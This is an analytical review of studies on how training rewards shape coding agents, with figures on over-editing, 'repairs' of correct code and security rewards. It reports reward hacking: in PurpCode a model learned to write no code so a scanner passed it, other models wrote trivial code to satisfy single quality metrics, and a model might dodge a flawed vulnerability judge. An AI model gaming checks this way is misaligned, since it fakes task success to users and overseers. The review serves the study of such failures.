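The benchmark remains hard for newer models. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra has the highest share of fully correct stages, at 16.3%. Erosion was much lower when models reasoned more. It fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at a higher setting for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 0.70 to 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra. At the higher setting, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity was 0.16, slightly below the average for the human projects, so coding agents do not inevitably write wordy code.

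*SWE-CI* follows real projects instead. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another edits the code to meet them. Neither agent may run the tests, though most programmers would let an agent do so. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but if each model were equally likely to go either way, at least 12 would show an increase about a quarter of the time. The paper suggests that agents meet the easy requirements first and use more trial and error on the hard ones later, so regressions could rise because the work gets harder rather than because the code gets worse. There is no run on human code at the same stage to separate the two explanations.

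The same paper compared successful solutions with the developers' own. For 15 of the 20 models, the agents' code scored better more often than the developers' did on a tool that checks surface rules such as line length and naming. All 20 did worse on the *maintainability index*, a score based partly on cyclomatic complexity. The agents also changed fewer lines, and the paper interprets the developers' extra lines as an investment in better structure. That may be right, but the index is another measure of complexity, and such measures failed to predict trouble in CodeThread.

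### People who inherit the code

In all these benchmarks, an agent does the later work, and agents may not have trouble with the same code as people. An agent can read a 240-line function in one go, while a person may need an afternoon to understand it and may then be afraid to change it. Code that is equally easy for an agent to extend could still be slower or riskier for a programmer to work on. Patel and colleagues did not include a group of people working on agent code because that would have required recruiting many developers.

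The nearest experiment with people is *Echoes of AI* (2025), which had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. The experiment found no systematic difference between how easily they extended the AI-assisted solutions and the unassisted ones.

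This is useful evidence because the later programmers were people and were randomly assigned the code they worked on. But the assistants helped developers who were writing the code themselves and could reject a bad suggestion. An agent that works alone for hours may produce quite different code. The participants also made only one change to an unfamiliar application, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a team works on the same code for a year.

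Field data doesn't settle whether agent-written code is harder to build on. Kraishan's search of deployed pull requests found that most agents added no more maintainability smells than people did, but it didn't measure how long later changes took. A better study would give similar teams projects with agent-written or human-written code that passes the same tests, then follow the teams for several months. It would record how long each change takes, what faults appear, and whether the tests pass.

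## What happens to the damage when the training reward changes

Several groups have tested the effect of the reward directly by training copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards. The models are small by current standards, and the groups mostly measured over-editing, so their studies provide less evidence about regressions and vulnerabilities.

People who blame the test-based reward for damage may mean that it *created* the damage, that it *worsened* damage the model already did, or that it *left in place* damage that a better reward would have removed. If the reward created the damage, the starting model should do almost none. To tell the other two claims apart, we need the measurements described earlier of the starting model, a copy trained on tests alone, and a copy trained on a different reward.

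### The same models trained on two rewards

Zhan and colleagues took all three measurements. They trained Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 5,274 short Python programs, each with a bug in a single line. One copy of each model received the test-based reward, and another received their PreciseCoder reward:

$$r = \tfrac{2}{3}\,T(\text{code}) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,F_1$$

$T$ is the test result, 0 or 1. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of edit precision $P$ (the share of edited lines that were needed for the fix) and recall (the share of the bugs that the patch repaired). To find the needed lines, the scoring program takes the known correct fix, swaps in the model's edit for one bug and reruns the tests. The smallest part of the edit that still repairs the bug counts as needed. When a patch passes all its tests, recall counts as 1, so $F_1 = 2P/(1+P)$.

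Suppose two patches pass the tests. One edits a single line, and the other edits ten lines when only one edit was needed. The test-based reward gives both a score of 1. Under the PreciseCoder formula, the small patch still scores 1, but the large one has a precision of 0.1 and an $F_1$ of 0.18, for a total score of 0.73.

The training procedure standardises $T$ and $F_1$ separately within each group of six attempts before adding them. If all six attempts pass, only differences in $F_1$ determine which attempts become more likely. The weight of one third on $F_1$ is low enough that a passing patch always gets a larger advantage than a failing one in the same group.

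The training data, prompt and optimiser settings were the same for both copies. The next table shows the results on 1,205 new buggy programs. Its last two columns come from 1,512 correct programs that the models also had to "debug":

| Model | Training | Passed the tests | Edited lines needed | Lines edited per task | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
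| 4B | None (starting model) | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| 4B | Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B | None (starting model) | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| 9B | Tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| 9B | PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| 27B | None (starting model) | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
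| 27B | Tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 27B | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

The PreciseCoder copies passed about as many tests as the test-only copies and edited far fewer lines. The test-based reward therefore left a lot of over-editing that these models could have avoided without solving fewer tasks.

### How much over-editing came before this training

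Zhan and colleagues' own figures don't support their description of the test-only reward as "the root cause" of over-editing and of bug hallucination, the "repair" of correct code. Before training, 64% of the lines that the 4B model edited were unneeded, compared with 70% afterwards. At all three model sizes, the rate of unneeded lines before training was already 88–96% of the rate after test-only training. For needless changes to correct programs, the rate before training was 86–94% of the rate afterwards.

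This training run therefore created very little of the damage, although any earlier reinforcement learning on tests may have created it.

### Whether test-only training made it worse

Edit precision fell after training at all three model sizes. Every line in a failed repair counts as unneeded, so the 4B model's precision should have risen when it repaired far more programs after training, but it fell by 5.8 points.

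Some of this could still be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs of test-only training. In a separate search over reward weights, the 4B model trained on tests alone had a precision of 33.4% instead of 30.0%. The 9B model's fall of 2.2 points is small enough to be noise. On another set of 484 bugs, which span several lines or come from whole repositories, test-only training changed precision by −2.7, +0.1 and −9.0 points at the three model sizes.

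The number of edited lines is harder to interpret. During training, the 4B model's average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines, but on the new programs it edited slightly fewer lines after test-only training than before. The new programs were filtered to exclude bugs that most models repair perfectly, which may be why the starting model's edits were so much larger there. Edit size and precision also don't always change together, since a few enormous rewrites can raise the average number of lines considerably but have little effect on average precision, where each counts as only one task.

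The result for the 27B model is the opposite on real repositories. When each copy was measured on the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, the starting model changed 62% more lines than the developers' fix, the test-only copy 47% more and the PreciseCoder copy 42% more. This comparison is rough because the copies solved somewhat different tasks, but it shows no sign that test-only training made the patches larger.

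#### Correct code

The figures for correct programs depend heavily on the prompt, which told the models to fix the bugs in code that had none. Zhan and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the model to look for a bug first and return the code unchanged if there was none. The models then left far more of the correct programs unchanged:

| Model | Starting model | Tests only | PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
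| 4B | 68.3% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| 9B | 71.0% | 51.5% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 75.5% | 67.9% | 80.4% |

The new prompt raised the starting models' rates by 34–44 points, while test-only training had lowered them by only 4–11 under the old prompt. Most of the needless repairs therefore came from the instruction, as the inputs explanation predicts.

The new prompt explicitly allowed the models to do nothing, but the gap between the starting models and the test-only copies widened to 8–20 points, with the test-only copies changing working code more often than the starting models did. This is good evidence that the training worsened bug hallucination. It doesn't show whether the reward or the data was responsible, because the training included no correct programs.

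PreciseCoder leaves correct code alone partly because of the limit on thinking. With the old prompt, the 9B copy used all 16,384 of its thinking tokens on 99% of the correct programs. It left the code unchanged in 52% of those cases, but in only 14% of the few cases where it stopped earlier, because by then it had usually concluded, wrongly, that there was a bug. The limit can't explain the whole difference between the rewards, because the test-only 9B copy ran out of thinking tokens on 91% of the programs and left only 34% of those unchanged.

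#### Broken programs

Test-only training also led the models to break fewer correct programs, even though they changed more of them. Among the programs that the 9B model changed, the share that then failed their tests fell from 29% to 16%. This is expected from a reward for passing tests, and at 9B the test-only copy did as well as PreciseCoder.

The pattern was different in repositories where the bug was already fixed. The 27B starting model broke 11.0% of them, the test-only copy 13.1% and the PreciseCoder copy 8.9%. If Zhan and colleagues used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the test-only copy broke only about ten more repositories than the starting model, which could be chance.

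Both measures count only failures that tests detect, so we don't know whether the test-only copies did more or less damage to untested behaviour.

### A clearer case of worsening

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, ran a similar comparison with older Qwen2.5-Coder models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained them to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Their method, EA-GRPO, reduces the reward of a passing patch according to its size:

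$$R = 1 - \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{D - \operatorname{mean}(D)}{\operatorname{std}(D)}\right)$$

$D$ is the number of edited lines divided by the length of the program, and the mean and standard deviation cover the passing attempts in the group. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A failing patch scores 0. The penalty applies only when enough attempts in the group pass, to avoid pushing a model that is still poor at fixing bugs towards tiny edits that don't work. Unlike PreciseCoder, the method needs no known correct fix during training.

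In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of attempts that passed the tests. The second is the share that passed with an edit no larger than the reference fix:

| Model and language | Starting model | Tests only | EA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 86.3% / 60.7% | 89.8% / 47.4% | 91.2% / 81.6% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% / 36.7% | 68.4% / 8.5% | 68.7% / 68.1% |
| 3B, Python | 53.8% / 33.7% | 80.5% / 34.3% | 79.1% / 68.0% |
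| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% / 34.1% | 47.9% / 18.6% | 52.6% / 37.4% |

In three of the four cases, the test-only copies passed more often but produced fewer minimal fixes than the starting model. Harder tasks can't explain the drop in minimal fixes, because solving additional tasks with large edits would leave that number unchanged. In the fourth case, the 3B model in Python, the copy produced about as many minimal fixes as before, but they made up a smaller share of its passing patches.

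Even with ten attempts per task, the 7B model found minimal fixes on fewer tasks after test-only training. The share of tasks where at least one attempt produced a minimal fix fell from 74% to 49% in Python and from 54% to 10% in Verilog. The training had almost eliminated minimal fixes on many tasks where the model used to find them.

The Verilog test programs come from the same collection as the training data, which may have made the effect unusually strong there. Even so, these falls are the best evidence that a test-based reward can worsen over-editing, because they are large and consistent. About 30% of the starting 7B model's passing Python patches were already larger than necessary, so the reward didn't create the problem.

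### Why edits could grow under a reward that ignores them

In the 4B and 9B models that Zhan and colleagues started with, smaller edits passed slightly more often than larger ones. That doesn't fit the simplest account of why training makes large edits more common, which is that they pass more often. Ke and colleagues take this view and write that the model makes large modifications to "hit" a correct solution.

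The order of events during training suggests another mechanism. For roughly the first 150 steps, the 4B model's edits grew and shrank with its pass rate, then kept growing after the pass rate levelled off. By then, all the attempts in many groups had the same score, so those groups no longer affected the model and little constrained the size of its edits.

When the right fix is a single line and a model already changes only that line, this kind of random drift in its habits can only add lines, because no smaller edit would work. If the extra lines don't cause tests to fail, the reward doesn't penalize them. This would explain how edits grew without any reward for large ones, though neither study tested it directly.

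Poor checking is a less likely cause, because the test-only 9B copy had usually looked at the buggy lines and still edited others. It quoted every buggy line in its reasoning on 78% of the tasks, compared with 43% for the starting model and 71% for the PreciseCoder copy.

Zhan and colleagues also gave an untrained 27B model the reasoning of different 9B models and had it write the repair. The 27B model's edit precision was 51.0% on its own, 53.6% with the starting 9B model's reasoning, 58.4% with the test-only copy's and 61.1% with PreciseCoder's. Test-only training apparently made the 9B model better at locating bugs, even though its own patches became less precise.

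### How easily other training reduces over-editing

Several quite different changes to training make the model's edits smaller. When Zhan and colleagues replaced $F_1$ with recall alone, the 4B model's average edit fell from 13.8 lines to 3.8, and its pass rate rose to 57.2%. Recall doesn't penalise extra lines, but it does require the edit to repair the bug when the scoring program inserts it into the known fix, where a complete rewrite may not fit. Rewarding edits in the right place can apparently achieve much of the reduction that penalising size would.

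In another experiment, they left the reward for buggy programs unchanged and added 1,055 correct programs to the training data, which earned the highest reward when the model returned them unchanged. The model then left more correct code alone, with a no-op rate above 70% at both 4B and 9B. The precision of its repairs to buggy programs also rose, from 30.0% to 53.9% at 4B and from 41.7% to 55.1% at 9B, but its pass rate fell by 3–5 points.

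So a reward based only on tests doesn't force a model to over-edit buggy programs, as long as other tasks teach it to limit its edits. But the added tasks had their own penalty for edits, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the reward.

A plain size penalty also does well. When Zhan and colleagues trained their own models with EA-GRPO, precision rose to 59%, 67% and 77% at the three sizes. The smaller models' pass rates were 2–5 percentage points lower than with test-only training. At every size, the models trained with EA-GRPO also broke more correct programs than those trained only on tests, so the edits they still made were no safer.

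#### Imitation, preferences and reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues asked which training method teaches minimal editing best. They planted between one and ten errors in each of 4,141 programs and trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four ways:

- Supervised training had the model imitate the known smallest fixes.
- Filtered imitation used the model's own passing repairs, keeping the three smallest of eight attempts.
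- Preference training showed the model its smallest and largest passing repairs of the same program and taught it to prefer the smallest.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded passing repairs with $0.1 - E$, where $E$ is the excess edit distance, and gave failed repairs −0.2.

Under the last reward, a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores less than one that fails.

The researchers tested the copies on types of error that had not appeared in training, and on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, to see what else the training had changed:

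| Training | Passed the tests | Excess edit distance | Change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Filtered imitation | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The supervised copy passed 93% of the tests on familiar types of error but less than half on new ones. It had learned to undo particular errors and had lost much of its general programming ability. Of the three methods that still worked on new errors, reinforcement learning gave the smallest edits. This remedy uses the same kind of algorithm as test-based training but with a different reward.

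A copy trained with reinforcement learning on tests alone had an excess distance of 0.189 and passed 73.5% of the tests. Adding the edit penalty reduced the excess to 0.050 and raised the pass rate to 78.2%. The test-based reward again left over-editing in place. The paper has no figure for the untrained model under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether the reward also made over-editing worse.

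It does give the untrained model's excess in a simpler experiment, where each program had exactly one error. That excess was 0.089, less than half of 0.189. But the excess after reinforcement learning and after filtered imitation was also only about half as large there as in the main experiment. If the untrained model's excess changed in the same proportion, it would be about 0.16 to 0.19 in the main experiment, close to the test-only copy's.

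Zhu and colleagues also trained only a small set of parameters added to the model. This worked almost as well as training the whole model, with an excess of 0.051. They conclude that minimal editing is a preference rather than a new skill. The preference carried over to real Java bugs, where the trained model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, although it fixed only 7% of those bugs.

### Rewards for secure code

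Security is harder to reward than small edits. A program can count the lines in a patch but can't reliably check that the patch is free of vulnerabilities. Researchers instead score security with scanners or trained models, and the coding agent may learn to score well without writing secure code.

In *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), the model received full reward if a Python scanner found nothing wrong with its code. The model learned to write no code, which the scanner always passed as secure. The researchers then gave full reward only for responses that contained secure code. A refusal without code received 0.8, because the model also had to learn to refuse malicious requests and the researchers considered a refusal better than vulnerable code.

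With that partial reward, a model that has a 70% chance of writing secure code still does better by refusing, which earns 0.8, than by trying, which earns 0.7 on average. Liu and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary programming tasks and harmless security questions, where refusing earned nothing.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, tried to prevent empty answers from the start. Their method, SecCoderX, uses a separate model with 8 billion parameters to judge whether code is vulnerable. It doesn't run tests during training. To keep the code useful, it compares each attempt with what the model wrote before training:

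$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{struct}})$$

$r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the judge finds the code secure and 0 otherwise. $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the code is close to its original length and −2 if the model deleted more than half of it. $r_{\text{struct}}$ measures how similar the code's structure is to the original, from 0 to 1, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer is correctly formatted. Secure code with the original length and structure earns 8 points, and vulnerable code of the same length earns 2. An empty, correctly formatted answer counts as secure but earns −3.

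The next table shows averages over two security benchmarks. The last column gives credit for secure code only to the extent that it also works:

| Model | Training | Secure | Working | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | None | 44.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | SecCoderX | 49.0% | 41.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | None | 47.6% | 52.4% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | SecCoderX | 55.4% | 51.0% | 31.9% |
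| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

The gains in code that is both secure and working are small, at 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Two earlier methods did worse on this measure than no training because more of the models' code failed to work. One of them, SafeCoder, lowered the 7B Qwen model's score from 32.5% to 20.2%.

When Wu and colleagues removed the vulnerability term from the reward, the 7B Qwen model's code was secure 48.1% of the time, almost the same as before training. The remaining terms kept the code similar to the original but didn't make it more secure. Training left the damage in place, though this reward wasn't based on tests.

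The judge is unreliable. On four collections of known vulnerabilities, it caught 81% of the vulnerable code, but about 41% of its alarms were false. A model could learn to avoid the patterns the judge flags and still write vulnerabilities the judge misses.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a reward that gave a weight of 0.6 to execution and tests and 0.4 to a security scanner. The scanner found nothing wrong with any output on the 20 evaluation prompts, so the results can't show whether the security term helped. The paper's preliminary tests of larger models illustrate a problem with scanners, which can pass code that doesn't work. StarCoder2 had the highest share of clean code (99.7%) but solved only 1.3% of the problems, while DeepSeek had the lowest share (96.3%) and solved 14.3%.

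None of these three studies compared the security of a model's code before and after training on tests alone, so whether the test-based reward makes code less secure is still an open question.

### Rewards for better checking

These studies don't measure untested regressions either. The closest comparison is in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, where the reward had four terms: a correct patch (weighted 3.0), tests that detect wrong patches (1.0), edits in the right place (0.4), and good working habits such as reproducing the bug first (0.2). Every correct patch therefore earned more than every incorrect one.

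The agent's tests rejected 73.0% of incorrect patches after an imitation stage and 87.4% after reinforcement learning. They also accepted more of the correct patches. Reinforcement learning with a test-based reward for correctness alone produced about a third of this improvement.

### Side effects that researchers didn't measure

A new reward can reduce one kind of damage and increase another. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the quality of AI-written code and found that only 70 measured any quality besides the one they set out to improve. Among the results that reported an improvement, nearly three in ten did not report correctness. In about another quarter, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower.

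The training studies described here all measured correctness, but most didn't measure security. Zhan and colleagues, for example, didn't test whether PreciseCoder's smaller patches were more or less secure. A model that learns to leave surrounding code alone might also leave out a security check that the request doesn't mention. A penalty on edits would discourage the model from reformatting the 140 lines in `billing.py`, but also from adding the check that keeps visitors inside the reports folder.

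Wu and colleagues didn't measure how much unneeded code their security reward produced. Because security fixes usually add lines, their length term lets code grow by up to half without reducing the reward. A model could use that allowance to add the redundant checks that reviewers complain about.

Kadam also found that models exploit rewards based on a single automatic measure of quality, for example by writing trivial code. In new experiments, security techniques reduced scanner warnings much more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

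One cheap alternative in those experiments was to have the model write several solutions and keep the one that scored best on tests and a code analyser. Of 66 techniques that Kadam ran on one current model, 51 beat a single ordinary attempt on their main target, but only one clearly beat this alternative, which is about as many as chance would produce.

The figures from Ke and colleagues allow a similar comparison for over-editing. The starting models' results over ten tries are the upper limit for any method of choosing among those tries. In three of the four cases, the rate of minimal fixes from a single try after EA-GRPO training exceeded that limit. For the 7B model in Python, the rate was 82%, against a limit of 74%. In those three cases, changing the reward therefore did more than choosing among the starting model's patches could have done.

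### What developers say they reward

If the companies behind widely used agents already reward more than passing tests, the damage those agents do can't come simply from a test-only reward. Cognition, for example, trained SWE-1.5 with quality rubrics as well as tests.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. Additional rewards cover coding style and communication, and penalties discourage poor use of tools, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Another penalty rises with session length, steeply at first and then levelling off, so extra effort lowers the reward more on an easy task than on a hard one.

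Most versions of GRPO, including PreciseCoder's, divide each group's scores by their standard deviation. If every attempt in a group is correct, a tiny difference in style then has as much influence as the difference between success and failure would in another group. Zhan and colleagues rely on this to teach precision in groups where all attempts pass. Cursor dropped the division because it gave small differences in behaviour too much weight. The strength of a reward for clean code therefore depends on details of the training procedure as well as on the reward itself.

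Cursor doesn't publish the weights of these rewards or compare the model with a copy trained on tests alone, so we can't tell how much damage the rewards prevented. The report mentions that during training the model developed an undesirable habit of leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments. Tests don't detect such comments, and the next programmer has to read or delete them. The penalty on long sessions counts thinking tokens, so it may have encouraged the model to think in comments instead, but Cursor doesn't give a cause. Cursor says it sometimes adds rewards to correct such habits.
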